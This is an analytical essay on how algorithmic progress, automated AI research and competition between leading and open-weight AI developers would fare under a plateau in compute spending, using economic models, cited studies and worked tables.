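Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of it is. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text that other models have written for training. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold.

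The role of better data weakens the case that progress depends on compute. According to Anson Ho, models improved considerably in the year before his review although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms. A company with a flat budget could keep paying people to write problems and check answers. But filtering a fixed amount of text can bring only limited gains. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiments were selected from the same web archive, and they did not test whether machine-written text can replace new human text.

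Larger models may also benefit less from filtering their training data. Careful data selection helps a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages many times, so developers may get better results from a larger, messier collection. A gain measured on small models can therefore disappear in frontier models.

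This supports Nesov's claim that most algorithmic gains do not compound over the years. He thinks an old improvement contributes to future progress only if it still works on new frontier models and still helps with the abilities that matter by then. Improvements in preparing pretraining data often fail the first condition, and training aimed at particular benchmarks fails the second. He also warns that some gains were never real. In one published comparison, a method seemed to halve the compute needed, but the advantage vanished after the usual final stage of training, in which the learning rate falls towards zero.

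One commenter objected that improvements such as the transformer keep helping at larger scales, and cited estimates of nearly 4x algorithmic progress a year as evidence that gains can compound for at least three years. Nesov answered that such estimates are based on indirect comparisons of models across different eras and tests, while he relies on a direct comparison of transformer designs.

The experiments partly support both. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, which is more than ordinary compounding would give. But smaller improvements, when combined, gave much less than the product of their separate gains. Similarly, in Patel and Han's study, data and design together improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, while their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold.

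A plateau would make Nesov's objection less important. Many improvements stop being useful because the next generation of models is much larger and needs something different. If the largest training runs stayed about the same size, last year's data and training methods would still suit this year's model, and researchers could build on them. They would then face the other limit, that a given design and body of text can only be improved so far.

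### The compute that experiments take

Developers use far more compute to find and test ideas than to train the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and the open OLMo 3 models are similar.

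Small tests use little compute but can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. Anson Ho thinks that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, although it became very valuable later. If companies can only recognise such methods on large models, slower growth in compute delays their discovery as well as their use.

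Companies can run more experiments even when their budgets are flat. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 10 for its final model and 90 for experiments, and needs a tenth of a unit for each reliable test. It can run 900 tests. During a boom, its total compute, its final model and the size of a reliable test all grow together, so it still runs about 900. If its budget goes flat and it keeps the final model the same size, cheaper chips give it 140 units the next year. That leaves 130 units for experiments, enough for 1,300 tests.

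The company gives up the benefits of a larger final model to run those extra tests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many good ideas remain at the current size and whether reliable tests need more compute as final models grow. Cunningham and colleagues say the second point is unclear and that attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive.

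### Progress at a constant price

No major developer has yet worked on a flat budget, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. The closest is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), which examines how fast benchmark scores rise when the cost of running the benchmark stays the same. The paper combines test results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

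The price of a given level of performance fell 5x to 10x a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. Counting only models that anyone can download and run, to limit the effect of competition, and then removing the improvement in chips leaves about 3x a year for better algorithms. This figure is for the cost of using a model, so its agreement with the widely cited 3x a year for pretraining means little. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model rose 3x to 18x a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length.

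Rising costs mattered most on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The study measures scores on a logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, so that progress doesn't appear to slow merely because scores approach 100%. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, scores rose 1.30 units a year. With cost held constant, they rose 0.68 units a year, about half as fast. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the faster rate and to 66% at the slower one.

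On the other two benchmarks, cost mattered much less. The best models improved only 12% faster than cost-adjusted models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and 14% faster on a mathematics test. *The Price of Progress* suggests that reinforcement learning raised those scores without directly making the models more expensive to run.

The samples are small, with 53 price records for the GPQA Diamond result and only 13 for the software result. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, but cost and date rose together in that group, so the method can hardly separate their effects.

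These results also cannot show what would happen if training budgets were flat. The study holds the price of answers constant, but the companies that made the models were spending more on training every year. Cheap models probably benefited from that spending, partly through distillation from expensive ones. Progress on a flat training budget would therefore probably be slower than the progress seen at a constant price in 2024 and 2025.

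### Whether reinforcement learning gets too expensive

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives another reason to expect slower progress. Ord examines charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. He estimates that raising the model's score on a mathematics exam from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computation when answering, or about 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Developers could afford very large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started with so little. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the cost of the whole training run several times over.

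If budgets stay flat and chips improve 1.4x a year, compute takes about 14 years to grow 100-fold and about 27 years to grow 10,000-fold. If Ord's ratio held for later models, reinforcement learning would contribute little during a plateau, and longer reasoning would make every answer more expensive.

But the ratio comes from one model and one kind of test, and better methods can change it. Anson Ho points to experiments in which improved reinforcement-learning algorithms made scores rise faster with compute. In the constant-price results, mathematics scores also rose quickly with little help from higher running costs, which counts against a pessimistic reading. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 5x to 10x a year, an answer that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. But prices fell that fast during the boom, partly because of competition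 and cheaper chips. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect diminishing returns from scaling up the same training, but a weaker reason to expect better training methods to stop appearing.

### How long progress would continue after compute slowed

Algorithmic progress would not slow immediately when budgets stopped growing, because researchers would still have untested ideas and recent discoveries not yet used in a large model. One commenter in the debate over Nesov's projection estimates that the rate of progress would take two to three years to halve after compute stopped growing.

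The standard model of research shows what this estimate requires. Let g be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for how g changes over time. With λ and β as in the theory of time horizons, it reads

(dg/dt) / g = λ × g_R − β × g

During steady growth, the two terms on the right cancel. If research effort suddenly stops growing, the first term becomes zero, and g falls to half its old value after 1 / (λ × g_R) years, where g_R is the earlier growth rate of research effort.

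Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has been growing about 3x a year, so g_R is ln 3, or 1.1. If λ is 1, the rate of progress halves about 11 months after effort stops growing. Effort has grown so quickly that all past research equals only 11 months of work at the current level, so another 11 months doubles the total. A lower λ makes the slowdown more gradual, and the halving takes two to three years if λ is between 0.3 and 0.46. At those values, doubling research effort speeds up discovery by only 23% to 37%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

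The table shows the total gain in algorithmic efficiency after budgets go flat in the hardware-only case, where experimental compute keeps growing 1.4x a year. The estimates are based on the assumptions that total research effort also grows 1.4x a year and that, in the long run, algorithms improve at the same rate as effort grows. The second assumption matches Cunningham and colleagues' figures for the past.

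| Years after budgets go flat | Progress stays at 3x a year | With the longer lag (2.5 years) | With the shorter lag (11 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.6x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 27x | 12x | 6.7x |
| 5 | 243x | 38x | 15x |
| 10 | 59,000x | 400x | 92x |

With the longer lag, effective compute, including the gains from cheaper hardware, would grow 2.2 times slower over the first five years than during the boom, and 2.7 times slower with the shorter lag. In both cases, it would eventually grow 3.5 times slower. But in the first year, algorithms would still improve 2.3x to 2.6x instead of 3x. Existing estimates of algorithmic progress are far too uncertain for anyone to detect such a small change, so the industry could be several years into a plateau before anyone could tell from the data how severe the slowdown would become.

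## Whether automated research can advance on a fixed stock of compute

The estimates of how algorithmic progress would fade assume that research effort grows no faster than the supply of chips for experiments. AI systems that do research could make it grow faster, because better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. How much the extra systems would achieve depends on how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can do so easily, a takeoff could begin during a spending plateau. If it can hardly do so at all, millions of AI researchers would spend their time waiting for test results, and progress would soon slow to the pace of hardware.

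### How far researchers can replace compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that converts inputs into output. Most work on this question uses some version of the following one:

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three start at 1, today's level. As a simplification, compute and labour each have a weight of one half. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

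Suppose a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and

F = (½ × 1 + ½ × 10)² = 30

so research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is ½, then ρ is −1 and

F = 1 / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 1.98

so effort doesn't quite double. A million times as many researchers would bring it a little closer to 2, and no number of them could push it higher.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
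|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | 25,000 | none |

Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Suppose a lasting rise in effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by the same factor. Reaching a ceiling of 5.7 would then add as much progress as about a year and a half at the boom rate of 3x a year, or about five years at the 1.4x a year that algorithms might manage under flat budgets. Reaching a ceiling of 32 would add about ten years of progress at the slower rate. Automated research could therefore provide much of a decade's progress at that rate without causing a takeoff. Once effort reached the ceiling, algorithms would again improve only as fast as experimental compute grew.

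The table holds experimental compute constant, but AI researchers also need chips to run. If σ is ½ and a company diverts half its experimental chips to running AI researchers, even an unlimited number of them would only bring its research effort back to its previous level.

### Records from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined people and compute between 2014 and 2024. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in that period, so the companies' response should reveal how well one replaces the other. The equation they fitted was

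ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of computation. The slope came out at 2.58. At that value, a tenfold rise in the relative cost of researchers goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per researcher, and the two inputs replace each other easily.

This version counts raw computation. But if researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, each test takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run. That number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. In the theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments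 are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results have opposite implications for a takeoff. With λ and β as in the earlier equations for research (λ for the response of progress to effort, β for how quickly ideas get harder to find), Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth on fixed compute become:

| Substitution between researchers and compute | Condition for a takeoff on fixed compute |
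|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ × labour's share of research effort is greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would have let human researchers set off an explosion on their own.

*More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms*, a forum post, argues that steady growth in chips speeds up progress but doesn't determine whether software improvement runs away, because the product of two exponentials is still exponential. If so, a spending plateau would delay a takeoff without preventing it. But the argument holds only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is at least 1. Below 1, once AI researchers are plentiful, the growth of compute limits the rate of progress.

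Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and the data are too weak to settle it. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no year-by-year records of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is very different, with 90% of compute going to experiments. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. But in the second version this ratio determines the number of experiments, so the study assumes that one of the two inputs it compares never changed. The second version explains 98% of the variation in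 the data, but this is not strong evidence for it because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

Whitfill and Wu's checks on the first version gave 1.5 for the years since 2020, 2.3 for DeepMind alone, and 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. They call these results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. This matters less in practice than it seems, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is more than 300 times today's effort. The second version stayed close to zero or below it in every check. The main disagreement is about what an experiment has to be, and a better estimate of the first version would not resolve it.

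### The case that the bottleneck comes late

Tom Davidson, who helped develop the takeoff formula discussed earlier, believes there may well be a ceiling on the pace of software progress, but one far above the present pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he responds to an argument by Epoch AI that used an elasticity of 0.7 from research on American manufacturing. At that value, unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Other estimates from the wider economy imply a ceiling between twofold and a hundredfold.

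Davidson thinks that with compute fixed, a ceiling on the speed-up from extra labour is implausible below ten times and doubtful below thirty. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few such ways to use extra workers. The manufacturing studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times faster.

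Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments can grow even when the stock of chips does not. A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and that the number of those does not rise. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because companies expanded their largest training runs faster than their total compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That would be strong evidence if the numbers were reliable, but he admits he isn't confident about them. A commenter noted that companies could have kept the same share of their growing compute for near-frontier tests.

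A spending plateau would ease this shortage, because a company that stops enlarging its final model can run more near-frontier experiments each year as chips get cheaper. But that growth, about 40% a year, is far too slow to produce a takeoff.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He argues that the differences within this range hardly matter early in a takeoff and become large only after research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that they matter sooner, since 1,000 times the labour raises effort tenfold at the low end of his range and 32-fold at the high end. Even a tenfold rise would be an enormous acceleration, so his main point still holds. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year, which is equivalent to more than ten years of progress at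 3x a year.

The most forceful criticism of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* came from a commenter on the forum copy, who thought Davidson had conceded too much. The commenter noted that experimental compute had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Neither has happened. Davidson agreed that this was compelling against a formula based on raw compute and moved his estimate of ρ further towards zero. He thought it was weaker against a formula based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed much less.

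The commenter then imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and are no more capable than OpenAI's median employee. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI, and that it would be an odd coincidence if extra ability stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson thought this was the best argument against a low ceiling. He noted, though, that a sceptic could accept the coincidence, since researchers keep asking for more compute and the aliens would have little use for it.

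Time can also be a bottleneck when compute is not. Some experiments must run in sequence, and adding researchers does not shorten a month-long training run. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that companies will get more wasted and repeated work as they add agents and compute, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Neither point depends on σ, so even a high elasticity would not guarantee a takeoff.

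### Whether AI research already sustains itself

An elasticity of exactly 1 has no ceiling, but it still makes a takeoff much harder. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate the returns to research from OpenAI's growth after 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7x a year, staff 2.3x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending. Using the logarithms of these growth rates,

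return = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

so doubling both people and compute would almost double algorithmic efficiency. If AI researchers multiply only the labour, and σ is 1, only labour's third of research effort grows with them. The return falls to about 0.3, far below the value of 1 that accelerating progress requires. Their other estimates, which use the number of published papers, have central values above 1, but all of them fall below 1 after the same correction.

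Ho and Whitfill don't treat this as a refutation. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, whose research inputs have probably grown more slowly than its own. Counting those inputs would lower the growth of inputs overall and raise the estimated return. The method also provides little evidence about what happens when AI researchers become more intelligent instead of more numerous.

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the abilities of released models. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone are enough to speed up progress while the number of people and the amount of compute stay fixed. Their condition is

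return to research × effort gained per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

where points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithms and research effort had been growing about 3x a year. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 (the number e) has added about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Each extra point of ability must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

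One estimate of how close the industry is to the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). Research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold to reach the threshold.

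A feedback loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up progress. On these figures, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 5.6%, then another of about 3.2%, and so on to a total of about 23%. AI help would then more than double the effect of every discovery, but progress would still depend on growth in people and chips. During a spending plateau, progress would be faster than without AI help, but it would still slow down.

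The true feedback is probably weaker than 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Speeding up people's work also raises total research effort by less than the speedup itself, because experiments need compute as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

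The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on an estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress. With Anson Ho's guess of 10x, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which would put the 9% above it. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort has grown faster than 3x a year, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

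Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, each of them would have added 19%, well above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, so a past result below the threshold is weak evidence about the next few years.

### What the companies' own measures can show

Most of the evidence on how far AI has automated research comes from the companies that sell the models. The table lists measures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

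| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's engineers | About 4x | Staff survey | People judge their own speed |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4x to 2x | METR's survey | People judge their own speed |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8x from 2024 to spring 2026 | Company records | More code need not mean more discoveries |
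| AI against people in research decisions at Anthropic | AI better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Company test | Single decisions, not whole projects |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | Company records | Shows use, not results |

Surveys are a poor guide to actual speed. Estimates of how much AI helped in early 2025 varied, and one influential study found that AI made experienced software developers slower. The coding figures are stronger evidence that AI does a large part of the programming, but programming is only one stage of research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the stages that are no faster limit the gain from speeding up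 the others. If AI makes 80% of a job a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes only 4.8 times faster.

As long as some tasks need people, a shortage of people can limit research before a shortage of compute does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research tasks as poor substitutes for one another and assuming that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If every 1% improvement in the technology shrinks this share by half a percent, a fourfold improvement halves it. The paper leaves the full role of experimental compute to later research.

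Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up the company's work and that this trend, taken far enough and "given enough compute", leads to a system that designs its own successor. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. If such a system could design its successor only while its owner kept adding chips, it would do little to shorten a spending plateau.

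A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues shows more directly what happens when a developer buys more AI labour. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers compete to train faster. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their gains almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run because they had used up the easy ideas. The agents' results come from a single run and a small model, and newer agents may get further. Still, they suggest that a hundred times as much AI labour may be worth much less than a hundred times as much human labour, even when compute isn't the obstacle.

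Agents' successes on such tasks could also produce a burst of progress that looks like the start of a takeoff. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. Total compute falls to 50.5% of what it was, so efficiency nearly doubles. It then stops improving until somebody makes the other step more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs.

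### Why the evidence so far cannot settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI have more chips for experiments every year, and their researchers also get more help from AI. Faster progress at these companies could therefore come from either the additional compute or the automation.

A simple example shows how much depends on separating them. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to K^a × L^b, and a company has quadrupled both its experimental compute and its supply of AI labour. Progress has become twice as fast. Any two exponents that add up to ½ fit this history perfectly. Now the budget goes flat, compute stays fixed and AI labour grows another hundredfold:

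| Compute's exponent (a) | AI labour's exponent (b) | Speed-up in the past | Further speed-up on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2x | none |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2x | 3.2x |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2x | 10x |

More years of the same kind of data would not help, as long as both inputs kept growing in step.

METR has come closest to separating the effect of AI help from that of added compute. It found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. If that is right, AI help or some other new input must have contributed. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing the whole time, so the finding does not show what its AI researchers could do with a fixed supply. Naam's explanation, that much of the gain came from catching up with rivals, would also fit the same scores.

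A spending plateau would eventually provide better evidence, since growth in compute would slow while AI systems kept improving. The evidence would still be hard to interpret, because companies would also hire fewer people, cancel risky projects and perhaps lose staff, and progress already under way would hide the effect of slower compute growth for a year or more.

### An experiment that would separate them

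Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets at random and measuring how much progress each one makes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying labour at random, using AI instead of human labour to reduce the cost. An AI company could combine these ideas by giving many small teams the same model and code, and asking each to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score. It would assign some teams 100 times the usual AI labour, some ten times the usual compute, some both, and the rest neither. The chips that run the AI researchers would need a separate budget from the chips that run experiments, because otherwise a team with more AI labour would also get more compute.

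Under the production function with equal weights, the teams' research effort relative to the last group would be:

| σ | 100 times the AI labour | 10 times the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.3 | 43 |

The most informative comparison is between teams with both AI labour and added compute and teams with AI labour alone. Adding compute makes teams with AI labour about nine times as productive if σ is ½, but only about 40% more productive if σ is 2.

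Agents may also duplicate one another's work, which would look like a shortage of compute. To tell the two apart, the company could give another group of teams ten times as much of both inputs. In the formula, their research effort rises tenfold whatever the value of σ. If they make progress only three times as fast, the shortfall comes from duplication.

The company would then have to retrain larger models with each team's method, since many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. It should also repeat the whole experiment at several model sizes. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is closer to the truth if the teams need ever more compute to make the same progress at larger model sizes, and their optimistic version is closer if tests on small models keep working. Only a few companies own enough chips to do this near the frontier, and they would have to take those chips away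 from their own products during the experiment.

A month-long trial would probably underestimate how well AI labour replaces compute, because teams need time to reorganise around having so much of it. A longer test could hold one research group's compute fixed for a year while its AI tools kept improving, and compare it with a similar group whose compute kept growing. The cheapest substitute, which Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but no AI company has yet published any such estimates.

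## What a spending plateau would do to AI companies and their rivals

If neither revenue nor automated research keeps budgets growing, spending could level off gently or crash. If it levels off gently, companies keep buying about as much equipment each year as before, better chips replace old ones, and total computing power still grows as fast as hardware improves. In a crash, companies nearly stop buying, some can't pay their debts, and the industry relies for a few years on the chips it already has. A gentle plateau mainly threatens the profits of the leading AI developers, because cheaper rivals get time to catch up. A crash also hurts whoever owns or financed the data centres.

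### Why cheap models catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones even if the leaders' budgets never stop growing. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one. Both start by spending $1,000 a year on training, but the leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year while the meek developer's stays the same. Each year both also get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms that are 2.8 times as efficient, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold.

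Loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, depends on effective compute C:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No model can get below a loss of 1.7, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts the distance to that floor by 30%. The table applies this formula to a leader whose budget keeps growing and a meek model whose budget goes flat after five years. The first $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, which leaves both models 0.85 above the floor. The leader's advantage cannot exceed the meek model's distance from the floor, and that distance keeps shrinking.

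| Year | Leader's budget if it keeps growing | Meek model's distance from the floor | Gap if the leader's budget keeps growing | Gap if it stops growing after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.088 | 0.064 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.022 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years. By year 15 the leader is spending $200 billion for an advantage of 0.034.

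When the leader's investment stops growing, it still spends 580 times as much as its rival, but both now improve at the same rate. The gap shrinks by 19% a year, halving every 3.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues also tried slowing or stopping investment growth after five years and found this hardly changed the gap. In the table, five more years of growth would have raised the leader's budget from $580,000 to $340 million but widened its advantage in year 10 by only 0.024.

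This calculation is based on the optimistic assumption that algorithms keep improving 2.8x a year after budgets go flat. If their progress slowed to 1.4x a year, the gap between the leader and the follower would take 6.6 years to halve, and the follower would need 9.5 years instead of 4.7 to match the leader's current model.

People who only run models catch up much faster than people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the model someone can run on a fixed budget per token gets effectively nine times larger every year. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train, so the user can soon run the best model there is. But somebody else has to train that model and make it available.

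### What a small difference in loss can hide

Loss is an average over every token, and a model can lack an important skill without its average rising much. Gundlach and colleagues give elementary arithmetic as an example, since few tokens depend on it. Suppose it decides one token in 10,000, and a model that can't calculate gives the right answer a probability of 10% where a better model gives nearly 100%. The difference in average loss is

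ln 10 / 10,000 = 0.0002

or about a hundredth of the smallest gap in the table.

Long tasks also magnify small differences, as in the 100-step proof. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks with several steps, the leader kept its advantage for longer. The leader's advantage may also last longer in contests such as cyberattack and defence, where being slightly better can be enough to win.

The most serious objection is that the formula describes learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and machine-written data let models learn things that the text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds for these methods. The result also depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the leader's advantage keeps growing for about a decade.

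The paper's test on real models had mixed results. Models that cost 50 cents to $1 per million tokens were rapidly approaching the best models on a benchmark of general knowledge. But with parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more recent test, although their developers also raise their budgets. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and *SoK* (2026) reviews how well language models find and fix software weaknesses.

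| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *SoK*, November 2026 | Twelve security benchmarks | 8 months |

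The four-month figure probably understates how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI also measures the gap as 8 points on its Capabilities Index, and the best models have been gaining 14 points a year, so the gap is about seven months of progress. Open models take longer to catch up on harder work. *SoK* reports that they reached expert level at finding and confirming software weaknesses about a year after the first system did.

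The lag is short considering how much less compute open developers use. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scores about the same as Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier and took roughly 86 times as much compute, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. If both developers had used equally good methods, the gap in ability would have been much larger, so followers gain a great deal from newer methods and from copying.

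If leaders slowed to 7 points a year and open developers kept gaining 14, an 8-point gap would close in about 14 months. It would probably take longer, because open developers have less to copy as they catch up. The plateau would also affect them, since newly cautious investors might be reluctant to fund models that a company gives away.

### Whether developers could live on existing models

A shorter lead over rivals means lower prices. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), finds that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Companies that mainly sell access to a model could lose their profit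 margins before they have anything else to sell, such as exclusive data or software that customers rely on.

A developer in trouble can cut research within months, whereas a data centre takes years to pay for itself. For example, a hypothetical company with revenue of 100 that spends 40 on serving customers and 90 on research loses 30. If it cuts research to 30, it makes a profit of 30. If rivals with open models then force its prices down by 40%, its revenue falls to 60 and it loses 10. If a glut of chips also halves the cost of serving customers, it makes a profit of 10.

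A developer could survive on existing models if chip prices fell as fast as the prices of its products. But a company with long contracts for computing capacity wouldn't benefit from cheaper chips. Each company would prefer its competitors to cut research first, since a company that cut alone would soon have a worse model than its competitors.

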